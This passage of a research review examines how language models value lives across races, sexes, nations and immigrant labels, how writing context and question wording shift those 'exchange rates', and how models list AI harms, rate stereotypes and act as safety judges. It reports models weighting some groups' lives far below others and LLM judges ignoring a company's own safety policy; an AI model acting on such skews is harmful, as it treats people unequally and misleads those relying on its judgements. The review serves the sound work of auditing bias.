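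Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices between groups varied with the question. They put white lives far below all others in questions about terminal illness, and at around half the value of others in questions about quality-adjusted life years. In questions about deaths, they put Middle Eastern lives below white ones. Arctotherium warns that many answers about deaths were invalid, perhaps because the models refused to choose. If a model refuses more often for some groups than others, dropping the refusals could skew the rates.

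The immigration results suggest that models also respond to the connotations of words. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" as the most valuable category and "illegal aliens" as the second least valuable. GPT-5 valued legal and undocumented immigrants about equally, and its published ratios imply that it valued a person in either group around 11 times as much as an "illegal alien". Since "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" are largely the same people, the difference can't be a view about whose life matters more. Most writers who use "illegal alien" are hostile to the people it describes, and a model may associate the phrase with that hostility.

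Only ICE agents, who enforce American immigration law, came lower in Haiku's ranking. Their lives were worth about a 7,000th of an undocumented immigrant's.

GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, shows how extreme ratios can mislead. In its run on deaths by country, one Pakistani life was worth almost 50 American lives. Arctotherium published some of the fitted utilities from this run. The death of one American has a mean of −0.026 and a variance of 0.30, and the death of one Pakistani has a mean of −0.049 and a variance of 0.57. Putting these into the Thurstonian formula gives only a 51% chance that GPT-5 Nano would choose the American death over the Pakistani one. The exchange rate comes from curves through many such points, so it need not match this single comparison, but "50 to 1" gives a misleading idea of how the model chooses between one person and another. The same run gave positive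 utility to Chinese deaths, so it could not produce an exchange rate for China.

The replication covered only 11 countries, tested most models on only some categories, and used one main measure of the value of a life. Arctotherium says the short list of countries "certainly affects the actual ratios".

Other experiments support the result on sex better than the one on race. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) asked six models to rate how acceptable it is to harm a man or a woman for a greater good. The average rating was higher for harming a man in all 120 combinations of model, act and stake, although the smallest gap was 0.03. Without a greater good, the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture were small. This experiment used ratings instead of forced choices, so the difference by sex does not depend on the Thurstonian method.

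*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas that stated a person's race, ethnicity or religion. For each group, it subtracted the share of decisions against the group from the share in its favour.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Muslim | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.0 | +1.4 | −4.1 | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −8.2 | −2.4 | −15.8 | +3.5 | −3.1 |
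| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −4.7 | −6.7 | −3.3 | +4.8 | −3.5 |

The figures are percentage points, for dilemmas that do not spell out the consequences. None of the three models favours white people least. DeepSeek V3.2 was also in the replication, where its choices put white lives far below all others, but in these dilemmas it leaned most strongly against Hispanic people. The two tests measure different things, since few of the dilemmas involve choosing who lives, but a model with a general rule that white people matter less should show some sign of it in both.

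### What the question implies

The first major objection to the exchange rates is that a model might treat the options as two pieces of news and prefer the better news, without assuming that the people in the other option will die. This reading is possible because the prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world".

Someone who values lives in Nigeria and the United States equally could still prefer news that a person in Nigeria has recovered from malaria to the same news from the United States. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so the recovery is simply good news, but a case in the United States may mean there is an outbreak.

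A reader of the paper made this argument in an online discussion and tested it on GPT-4o with the published code. The reader kept the original question but stated in each option that the people in the other option would die. The middle row below combines two of the reader's figures.

| | Original wording | Deaths made explicit |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
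| American lives equal to one Nigerian life | 12 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the ratios became much smaller. If the slopes are equal, the gap between American and Japanese lives fell from 1.8 times the slope to 0.5 times. The reader's figure with the original wording was 6.2, well below the published figure of about 10, although the paper's first author said that repeated runs gave nearly identical rates.

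The first author replied that the prompts were meant to compare the states of the world implied by each observation. On this account, making the deaths explicit describes different states, so different utilities are not surprising. The researchers had also tried adding "who would otherwise die" to the options, to rule out differences in health care between countries, and the rates hardly changed. The first author added that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so learning that some people in a country are terminally ill reveals little else about that country.

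This reply partly answers the malaria example, but it weakens the published claim. If the rates measure how good a piece of news is, they don't measure the value of a life in the ordinary sense, and "GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes them poorly. The reader's wording is closer to an actual trade, and it gave a ratio below 2.

Other critics questioned whether answers to a bare hypothetical are evidence of how a model gives advice. A charity that asks GPT-4o to compare two health programmes does not ask it to choose A or B, and a model that chooses Japan in the experiment could still count lives equally in a spreadsheet. The first author replied that a stated preference can be worrying in itself, as it would be if a person said they hated people from some country. Mazeika and colleagues had also compared fitted utilities with free-text answers, for example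 about which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time, but these questions were also hypothetical. The subtitle of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* refers to a "utility-behavior gap", which suggests that fitted preferences can be a poor guide to what a model does.

None of these experiments let the model answer that the two options were equally good. Mahajan and colleagues found that models comparing abstract values often give that answer when it is allowed. Someone who believes that all lives are equal could still have to choose between one Nigerian and one American, and a slight habit in those choices would show up as an exchange rate between their lives.

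### Giving the model time to reason

In the same discussion, the paper's first author said that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates "much closer to 1", but gave no figures. The first author compared answers without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people, and accepted that the models do not have a single utility function. How highly a model rates an outcome may depend on how much computation it can use before answering.

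If the effect is general, it limits how far the replication applies to current use, because Arctotherium tested every model without reasoning and many people now use models that reason before they answer. Systems that sort emergency calls or moderate posts may still run without reasoning to save time and money, and the single-letter answers are more relevant to them.

Lee and colleagues' results on inaction show that reasoning does not remove every skew. The remark about exchange rates needs published numbers before anyone relies on it.

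### The same choice in a different piece of writing

People usually ask a model to choose as part of some larger task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the task changes the choice. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model, chose between the same pairs of options in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script, and a neutral version with only the question. The models made more than 1.2 million choices in total and could write several hundred words of reasoning before each one.

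For the part of their study on utilities, Trhlik and colleagues chose 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven world regions, sums of money, animals saved, and world events such as nuclear war. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between pairs of contexts, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes about human life were among the least stable, and world events were the most stable.

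The exchange rates changed more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This median factor was 1.69 for the small Llama model and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers compared lives with $1 million or $100 million, it was about 1.9, so the apparent price of a life could almost double depending on what the model was writing.

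These figures do not apply directly to the ten-to-one rate for GPT-4o. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's, whereas the original method finds the numbers of people at which two utilities are equal. Suppose saving one person has a utility of 3.0 in one region and 2.7 in another. The ratio of the utilities is 1.1, but with a slope of 0.3, the original method would give a rate of 2.7. The median of 2.47 also covers all kinds of pairs, such as elephants and money. Part of the factor is probably due to chance, because the largest of five noisy estimates is always above the smallest. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55.

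Still, the changes in rank show that context has a real effect. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices in the school essay put preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. The same happened for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts, so an auditor who used only the neutral version would have missed this ranking.

In a related experiment, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate Thurstonian model for each of several characters that one language model played. The utilities were for tasks, not lives, and most correlated only weakly between characters, with no correlation above 0.51. Changes in preferences are less surprising when a model is told to play an "evil" character than in the experiment on writing contexts, where the model was not told to play anyone else.

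### Does the same bias appear in rankings of places?

Exchange rates are one way to measure how models treat different parts of the world. Another is to ask them which of two places is better in some respect. Kerche and colleagues put 20.3 million such questions to GPT-4o-mini, about countries, cities and neighbourhoods. They concluded that ChatGPT systematically favours the Global North (roughly the richer countries), and called this a built-in feature of generative AI. The answers were 97% consistent when the researchers repeated a question with the places in reverse order.

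Trhlik and colleagues re-examined this claim on a smaller scale, with 15 countries. They asked models four subjective questions about which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture. They also asked two questions, on democracy and life expectancy, whose answers can be checked against published indicators. Each model compared every pair of countries in every writing context.

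Choices differed significantly between two contexts in 37% of comparisons. For Llama 3.3 70B, rewording the question changed the choices significantly in only 10% of cases, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%. The gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries changed by an average of 1.9 places on the subjective questions and 0.4 places on the objective ones.

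Relative to their own averages, all five models shifted towards the Global North in the neutral context and towards the Global South in the video script. A standard audit uses the neutral version, so it would find more northern bias than an audit using most of the other contexts. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Mistral (French), Qwen (Chinese) and Claude (American) all leaned towards the Global South on the subjective questions.

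The general claim that language models favour the Global North no longer holds. The original audit may still describe GPT-4o-mini correctly in the neutral context, since that model was not among the five.

Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with GPT-4o-mini, which ranked places in rich countries higher, on more than 97% of their questions, so GPT-4o should rank them higher too. Yet in the choices about lives, GPT-4o ranked Nigerians first and Americans last. A single preference for rich or poor countries cannot explain both results. A model can learn to describe Switzerland as pleasant and also learn to value saving lives in Nigeria especially highly. A user who wants to know whether a model will treat two countries equally in a particular task therefore has to test it on that task.

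### Pretraining, post-training or the method

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that pretraining shapes these preferences. They found that more capable models have similar utilities, which could be because developers train them on overlapping text. But they list only chat models, and developers also use similar methods and aims in post-training. Without base models, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The similarity also covers a broad set of outcomes, so it provides little evidence about how models value lives in particular.

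Trhlik and colleagues suggest something similar about the effect of context, because that effect appears in models from three countries and with different architectures. They did not test base models either, and all five models they tested probably had some post-training for conversation.

The replication gives mixed evidence on the role of training data. American and Chinese models had much the same pattern on race, as we would expect if it came from web text they all share or if their developers all rewarded special care towards minorities. The country results differ so much between models, even among GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, that shared text alone is a poor explanation for them. Arctotherium suggests that Grok 4 Fast treats lives almost equally because of either deliberate training by xAI or unusual data from the social network X, but has no evidence for either explanation.

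Post-training can change these choices. Mazeika and colleagues changed them by training a small Llama model to imitate a simulated citizens' assembly, but this does not show that post-training created the original preferences.

No one has yet produced evidence on these choices equivalent to Waight and colleagues' evidence on Chinese state media. A first step would be to put the same choices to a base model and its chat version, with a few worked examples in the prompt. If both favoured Nigerian lives to the same degree, post-training would be an unlikely cause. The questions should state the deaths explicitly. On GPT-4o, that change alone removed about 70% of the gap between American and Japanese lives, measured in slopes, so tracing the original ten-to-one ratio to a corpus would mostly mean trying to explain an effect of the question's wording.

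## Listing and rating the social harms of technology and speech

A software company may ask a model what could go wrong with its new product, and a publisher may ask whether a story contains harmful stereotypes. Such requests are more likely than asking a model to choose between Nigerian and American lives, which few people will ever do. The model can leave a whole kind of harm off the company's list, so that it counts as zero in any later estimate, and it can rate harms to some groups too low when it judges the publisher's story.

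### Predicting the harms of an AI system

Some researchers have proposed using language models to brainstorm for impact assessments. A developer describes a planned system, and the model suggests harms it might cause. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) tested whether training on news coverage changes the suggestions. The strongest model it used was GPT-4, so we can infer little about current systems from its scores, but the experiment shows how the choice of training data affects the harms a model lists.

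They collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Outlets in the United States and India supplied 64% of them. Only 19.1% of the articles mentioned a negative impact. From each of these, GPT-3.5 extracted a description of the technology, leaving out any concerns, and a list of the negative impacts in the article. This gave 37,689 pairs, each matching a description with one impact.

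Allaham and Diakopoulos used most of the pairs to fine-tune two models that had not been trained as assistants, GPT-3 and the much smaller Mistral-7B. They then gave 514 new descriptions to these models and to two chat models they had not fine-tuned, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and prompted each model for one negative impact per description. For Neuralink's brain implants, GPT-4's answer was that hackers could misuse a person's private thoughts, and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B's answer was mind control.

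All of GPT-4's answers were negative impacts, compared with 91% for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B and 85% for the fine-tuned GPT-3. The valid answers were similar in quality but differed more in the subjects they covered. The table shows the share of impacts in six of the ten categories.

| | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, tuned on news | Mistral-7B, tuned on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
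| Societal impacts, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts, such as job losses | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| AI governance, such as lack of accountability | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Difficulty of detecting AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous vehicles and drones | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

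The fine-tuned models covered all ten categories, while each chat model missed two. If GPT-4 had followed the proportions in the news, about 16 of its 514 answers would have fallen into the two categories it missed, so it probably didn't miss them by chance. However, each model gave only one impact per description, and GPT-4 might have mentioned a drone crash if the researchers had asked for ten impacts.

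The difference in emphasis is larger. The chat models wrote about economic harm two to three times as often as the news did. Since both versions of Mistral-7B share their pretraining, the gap between them must come from their later training or their different prompts.

Allaham and Diakopoulos used the news as their standard, which favours models trained on it. About 28% of GPT-4's answers would have to move to other categories to match the proportions in the news, compared with about 10% for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. So the tuning worked, but resembling the news makes a list of harms better only if journalists cover the right harms in the right proportions.

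### What the news leaves out

Training on news fills some gaps and creates others. Academic work on AI harms discusses alienation and loss of agency, for example, but these did not appear as impacts in the news articles. In *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) note that the fine-tuned models therefore did not generate them either. Newspapers over-report dramatic deaths, so they could also give too much space to dramatic failures of AI.

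Developers can change these proportions. Allaham and Diakopoulos suggest that if assessors agreed to pay more attention to environmental harm, they could add more examples of it to the training set. Environmental harm would then appear more often in the model's output, although the harm would be no greater. How often a category appears in the output is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does.

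The training set also contains no benefits. The researchers excluded every article that described no negative impact, so a model trained on the remaining pairs learns to answer any description of a technology with a harm. Earlier research found that news articles discuss AI's benefits more often than its risks, so the selection reverses the balance of the original coverage. That is reasonable for a brainstorming tool, but a hospital that used the same model to decide whether to buy a diagnostic system would see only arguments against it.

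Even for harms, the list doesn't include probabilities, severities or the number of people affected. A hospital that only counted the items on each side would treat a rare inconvenience and a common injury as equal.

### Whose news

The harms a model learns from the news also depend on which outlets the news comes from. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared coverage of AI in six countries. GPT-4o extracted 36,793 negative impacts of AI from articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, then sorted them into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned three of these categories.

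| | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Tuning a model on South African news would expose it to far more examples of economic harm than tuning it on Israeli news. In every country, the least covered category was harm from the way people use AI, such as over-reliance and loss of autonomy. The earlier corpus had a similar gap.

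The categories partly hid political differences within the United States. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 24.9% for left-wing outlets. But right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots that disfavoured conservatives, and about moderation systems that flagged insults to women more readily than the same insults to men. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. Two models could therefore list discrimination equally often but refer to different victims.

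Collecting more news does not by itself give each viewpoint equal weight. Right-wing outlets supplied 5.8% of the American articles, while outlets rated left of centre supplied 53.4%. A model tuned on the whole American sample would mostly learn the concerns of the left-of-centre outlets.

Allaham and colleagues did not train models on these subsets, so the claim that models would inherit the differences is an inference. The experiment by Feng and colleagues supports it, because extra pretraining on partisan text shifted the political answers of small models. The percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, and they used only English-language outlets.

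Sorting the impacts into categories also adds some uncertainty. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) reports that a language model matched the MIT repository's classifications 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were risks that fit two categories, such as AI-generated content that spreads both false information and discrimination. A difference of one or two points between countries therefore means little, but sorting is much less likely to explain the 20-point gap between South Africa and Israel.

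Other sources have different gaps. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) built its list of AI harms from Reddit comments, which can include everyday experiences that never become news. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the list probably under-represents harms to older people, women and people who don't speak English. Adding reports from other groups might solve this, but more Reddit comments would not.

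### Rating stereotypes

Once a harm is on the list, someone has to judge how bad it is. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people judged the harm of stereotypes that the models had produced.

They had 23 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as a low income, and a situation, such as a job interview. The model invented the rest. The researchers then looked for traits that occurred together unusually often. For a specified trait *a* and an invented trait *b*, they calculated

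*lift = P(b | a) / P(b)*

A lift of 2 means *b* is twice as common in stories about characters with trait *a* as in all the stories compared. Le Jeune and colleagues kept the statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2, which gave 1,580 associations. For example, all 23 models linked low income with little education, and ten linked high income with being Jewish.

A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that each association reinforces a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association. The models then answered the same question three times for each association.

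The average ratings of models and people correlated at 0.64, and their rankings at 0.62. Models and people therefore broadly agreed, and the correlations might be somewhat higher with more than eight people per association, since small groups give noisy averages.

Le Jeune and colleagues also report that models and people agreed 77% of the time when they sorted associations into "harmful" and "benign". But people rated 666 of the 784 associations found across all languages combined, or 85%, as benign. A judge that called everything benign would therefore have agreed with people 85% of the time on that set, as often as the best models did in the comparison. The correlations are better evidence that models can distinguish more harmful stereotypes from less harmful ones.

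Disagreements between models and people followed a consistent pattern. On average, models rated the associations 0.11 points less harmful than people did. The gap was between 0.13 and 0.31 points for nine attributes, including income, education, employment, age, religion and immigration status. Models' harm ratings were higher than people's for gender, by 0.12 points, and for whether a character was transgender or cisgender, by 0.15 points.

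These differences are small on a five-point scale, and part of the underrating comes from the models' general leniency. Relative to their average gap, models overrated gender by about 0.23 points and underrated even the most neglected attribute by only about 0.20. The results therefore show at least as much extra concern for gender as neglect of class. A shift of this size would rarely change the verdict on a blatant stereotype. It could matter more to a publisher that reviews only passages rated above a cut-off, because borderline stereotypes about poor people would fall below it more often.

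### Possible causes of the gap

Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that developers' safety training has concentrated on gender and neglected class. This fits the direction of the gap, which appears in American, European and Chinese models after adjusting for general differences in strictness. But they did not test base models, so the gap could instead come from pretraining. They also suspect that models share many stereotypes because they share pretraining data. They found no clear relationship between the amount of training text in a language and the number of harmful associations in that language, but the amount of text is a poor guide to its content.

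Models might also be more likely than people to treat a stereotype as acceptable when it is statistically accurate. Low income and little schooling often go together, but a writer who always makes poor characters uneducated can still reinforce class stigma. If models give accuracy more weight, they could underrate the harm of many socio-economic stereotypes without being insensitive to class in particular. The panel and the models also judged whether each pattern is common in real life, so the researchers' data could help test this explanation.

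The gap also depends on whose judgement is the standard. About 90% of the panel was white, and everyone on it lived in Britain. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that another panel might produce a different list of underrated attributes. They also found that roughly half of the models' harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages, so the British raters may not have recognised some stereotypes that would offend people elsewhere.

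Whatever the cause, the gap makes it risky to let a model check its own writing. Education, employment and income were among the attributes with the most harmful associations in the stories, and models underrated the harm of associations involving them. A model that reviewed its own stories would therefore be too lenient about some of the attributes that most needed correction.

### Old news and new events

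The age of a corpus can skew judgements too. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that assigns topic labels to news stories. Its developers trained it on New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, using labels from the newspaper's archive. One of these labels, "blacks", now sounds dated and alienating. It appeared on 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the archive.

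Bhargava and colleagues slightly reworded articles and measured how the program's score for this label changed. Words such as "racism", "minorities" and "Hispanic" raised the score. They then tested stories about more recent events and applied the label to any that scored 0.2 or more.

| Story | Score for "blacks" |
|---|---|
| Anti-Asian hate during the pandemic, CNN | 0.04 |
| Anti-Asian hate during the pandemic, Fox News | 0.35 |
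| Black Lives Matter, three stories | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| Black Lives Matter fundraising, Fox News | 0.02 |

The Fox News story about anti-Asian hate got the label mainly because it contained the word "racism". The story about fundraising did not get it because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", which became common after the training articles were written. *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025) calls the label a "racism detector", but the CNN result shows that it was unreliable. The program was reacting to particular words, much as model judges can when they ignore context.

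The old coverage also affected which stories about Black Americans the program recognised. Many of the highest-scoring articles from the archive and the national press were about police, courts and discrimination. Articles from Black media covered a wider range of subjects, and the program's predictions for them were less certain. Someone who used the label to find problems affecting Black communities could therefore find many stories about police violence but miss other problems that those communities' journalists considered important.

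The evidence linking this skew to training data is unusually direct, because the old label is in the archive and closely follows the articles' use of the word "blacks". But the researchers did not train a second version on newer articles for comparison, and the table covers only six hand-picked stories, too few to estimate an error rate.

Bhargava and colleagues extend their warning to large language models in general, which goes further than their experiment. The program they tested represented each word by a fixed set of numbers, whereas a current language model interprets a word using the text around it and was probably trained on many uses of "BLM". Current models can still have trouble with language newer than their training data. A moderation system might overlook a slur coined last month unless its developers supply recent examples or the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.

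## Telling a skew from an artefact of the question

Le Jeune and colleagues needed a panel's ratings for comparison to conclude that models underrate stereotypes about poor people. An auditor who suspects a skew can make four kinds of comparison, each supporting a different conclusion.

| What the auditor compares | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with measured quantities, such as recorded deaths | Whether estimates are too high or too low, and by how much | Where the error comes from |
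| Answers with human ratings | Where the model and those people differ | Whether either is right |
| Answers to matched items that differ in one attribute | Whether that attribute changes the answer | Which answer is right |
| Answers with how often a topic appears in a corpus | Whether judgements follow the amount of text | Whether the text causes the judgements |

A model that calls a 2% risk "likely" every time is consistent but wrong, so consistent answers are no substitute for these comparisons. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models put probabilities and uncertainty into words, and found that their wording was generally consistent but matched the actual figures poorly, especially for uncertainty.

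### Measuring error against coverage

Deaths from different causes vary by factors of thousands, so simply subtracting the record from the estimate would let the largest causes dominate. A signed log error treats them all alike:

*error = log₁₀(estimate / recorded deaths)*

An error of 0 means the estimate is correct, 1 means it is ten times too high, and −1 means it is ten times too low. Over-coverage can use the same kind of scale:

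*over-coverage = log₁₀(share of coverage / share of deaths)*

For homicide in the New York Times, where the ratio was 43, this gives 1.6. The auditor then fits a straight line:

*error = intercept + slope × over-coverage*

The table shows five causes of death from a longer list for an invented country. All the numbers are made up.

| | Recorded deaths | Model's estimate | Coverage ratio | Over-coverage | Error |
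|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 50,000 | 60,000 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.079 |
| Road crashes | 4,000 | 8,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.301 |
| House fires | 1,000 | 2,500 | 10 | 1 | 0.398 |
| Murder | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 0.699 |
| Plane crashes | 10 | 80 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.903 |

The average over-coverage is 1 and the average error is 0.476. To find the slope, multiply each error by that item's distance from the average over-coverage (−2, −1, 0, 1 and 2), add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared distances:

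*slope = (−0.158 − 0.301 + 0 + 0.699 + 1.806) / 10 = 0.205*

*intercept = 0.476 − 0.205 × 1 = 0.271*

The intercept is the expected error for a cause that gets its fair share of coverage. Since 10^0.271 is 1.87, this model would overestimate such a cause by almost a factor of two. The slope means that each tenfold increase in over-coverage multiplies the estimate's error by 10^0.205, or 1.6. If an estimate is a mixture of the truth and the amount of coverage, as in the earlier illustration, the slope is the weight *w* on coverage. A slope of 0 means that errors are unrelated to coverage, 1 means that they grow in proportion to it, and a negative slope means that the model overcorrects.

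An intercept alone does not change the ranking of hazards, while a slope moves the hazards that writers over-report up the ranking. The intercept also depends on how the auditor measures coverage. If the auditor used raw mentions per death instead of shares, the slope would be the same but the intercept would be meaningless.

In these five items, as is common in real lists, the most over-covered causes are also the rarest. A model that was unaffected by coverage but pulled all its estimates towards the middle would overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, which would also produce a positive slope. A sensitivity exponent below 1 has the same effect. In the table, the errors correlate at 0.99 with over-coverage and at −0.99 with the logarithm of recorded deaths, so the auditor cannot tell from these data which of the two matters. The auditor should add the logarithm of recorded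 deaths to the regression as a second predictor and include items that break the pattern, such as a rare disease that newspapers ignore.

Mistakes in the records can also create a slope, because error and over-coverage are both calculated from recorded deaths. If the records miss half the deaths from some cause, both rise by 0.3 for that cause. Real estimates would scatter far more than these invented ones, so a useful test needs dozens of items.

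### When people are the standard

Many harms have no recorded value, so auditors compare the model's judgements of them with human raters' judgements. Close agreement can be misleading if the raters' standard matches the one the model learned in training.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this on 13 language models used as judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges classified requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe under a written policy, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Deleting the policy from the prompt changed the judges' average accuracy by no more than about 0.02.

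The researchers then changed the policy. Under one version, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sex was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. On requests in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new policies, but they changed only about 5%.

When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "category 1" and "category 2" but kept the same rules, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, so misunderstanding the rules cannot fully explain the first result. The judges seem to apply a boundary they learned in training when they see the word "unsafe". Alloula and colleagues attribute this boundary to safety post-training, but they did not test base models. Relabelling improved accuracy under the changed policies in eight of ten comparisons, but it is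 not a reliable fix, since in one of the other two it lowered accuracy from 68% to 49%.

A company that asks a model to judge harm by the company's own definition may get verdicts based on the model developer's definition instead. Comparing the model's verdicts with those of human raters would reveal this only if the two definitions led to different verdicts on the test items.

### Changing one thing at a time

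Matched items can reveal an effect without an answer key. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, the benchmark that Itzhak and colleagues used, Malberg and colleagues call the neutral prompt the control and the one with a possible trigger the treatment. The usual score is

*score = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)*

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are the two answers, and *k* is 1 or −1, which keeps the sign consistent when the order of the options changes. The division makes the score depend on the starting point. The score is 0.33 if the treatment raises a probability from 20% to 30%, but only 0.125 if the probability rises from 70% to 80%.

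Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests. They also scored a program that answered at random. Its scores averaged about zero because positive and negative scores cancelled out, but their absolute values averaged 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 language models. An auditor who ignores the signs of the scores can therefore mistake noise for bias.

The benchmark's availability test, in which the treatment adds a recent example of the outcome, cannot measure a skew from the training corpus, because the corpus affects both answers. Suppose the true probability is *t*, the model has learned from the news to overestimate it by a factor *s*, and the example raises its answer by a further factor *r*. The control answer is *st*, the treatment answer is *srt*, and the score is

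*(srt − st) / srt = 1 − 1/r*

The skew *s* has cancelled out, so a model that overestimates plane crashes a hundredfold would get the same score as an accurate model, as long as the example moved both answers by the same factor. A positive score also does not always indicate a mistake, since a recent case can be real evidence that such cases happen. To detect a corpus skew with matched items, the auditor would need two outcomes that happen equally often but receive different amounts of coverage.

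The questions being compared can also differ in answer format. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, compared yes-or-no questions with choices between two specific answers. They found that models' known tendency to favour the word "no" was strongest when the models lacked the knowledge to answer. Offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduced this tendency, while asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it.

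Models probably know less about chemicals that few people write about, so they may answer "no" more often when asked about them. This could mislead someone who compares judgements with corpus frequency, because obscure chemicals would look safer than famous ones if the question is "Is this chemical dangerous?" and more dangerous if it is "Is this chemical safe?" Song and colleagues did not test this case, but asking both questions would expose the problem.

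### How common a topic is in web text

Alloula and colleagues compared judgements with corpus frequency. They added short explanations of unfamiliar terms to requests and counted how often the judges changed their verdicts. One set had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge. The other had 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, close to the end of many judges' training data.

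The researchers used word frequencies in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text, to estimate how familiar a request would be. They counted words in a sample of 10 billion tokens for each language and discarded the 200 most common. They then scored each request by the frequency of its rarest remaining word, on a logarithmic scale.

In the four-language set, the judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of requests when the context changed. They changed their verdicts about twice as often on the requests with new slang and events. In both sets, the rarer a request's rarest word was, the more often the judges changed their verdicts.

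The measure is weak when old words take on new meanings. For example, "learn Chinese" has become an insult for struggling athletes, implying that they may soon have to play in China. Both words are common, and none of the judges changed its verdict after reading the explanation. The measure also uses the same frequency scores for all 13 judges, although their training data differed.

A judge whose verdict stayed the same after an explanation was added may have been right already, because the explanations never changed the correct label. The explanations brought no consistent improvement on the four-language set, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms. On the new slang and events, the judges' average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 0.06.

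The result therefore suggests that judges hold firmer views on familiar subjects, but it does not show whether those views are too harsh or too lenient. A word can also be common in text because the thing it names is common in life. Testing for a skew requires knowing the direction of each error and how much text over-covers the subject, as in the regression on causes of death.

### A personality made by the questionnaire

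A model may have no consistent view of a subject even if its answers to many questions about it all point the same way. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compared 56 post-trained models with large samples of people on tests of personality and attitudes to risk.

A good personality questionnaire includes statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who habitually picks high numbers agrees with both. Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as

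*answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise*

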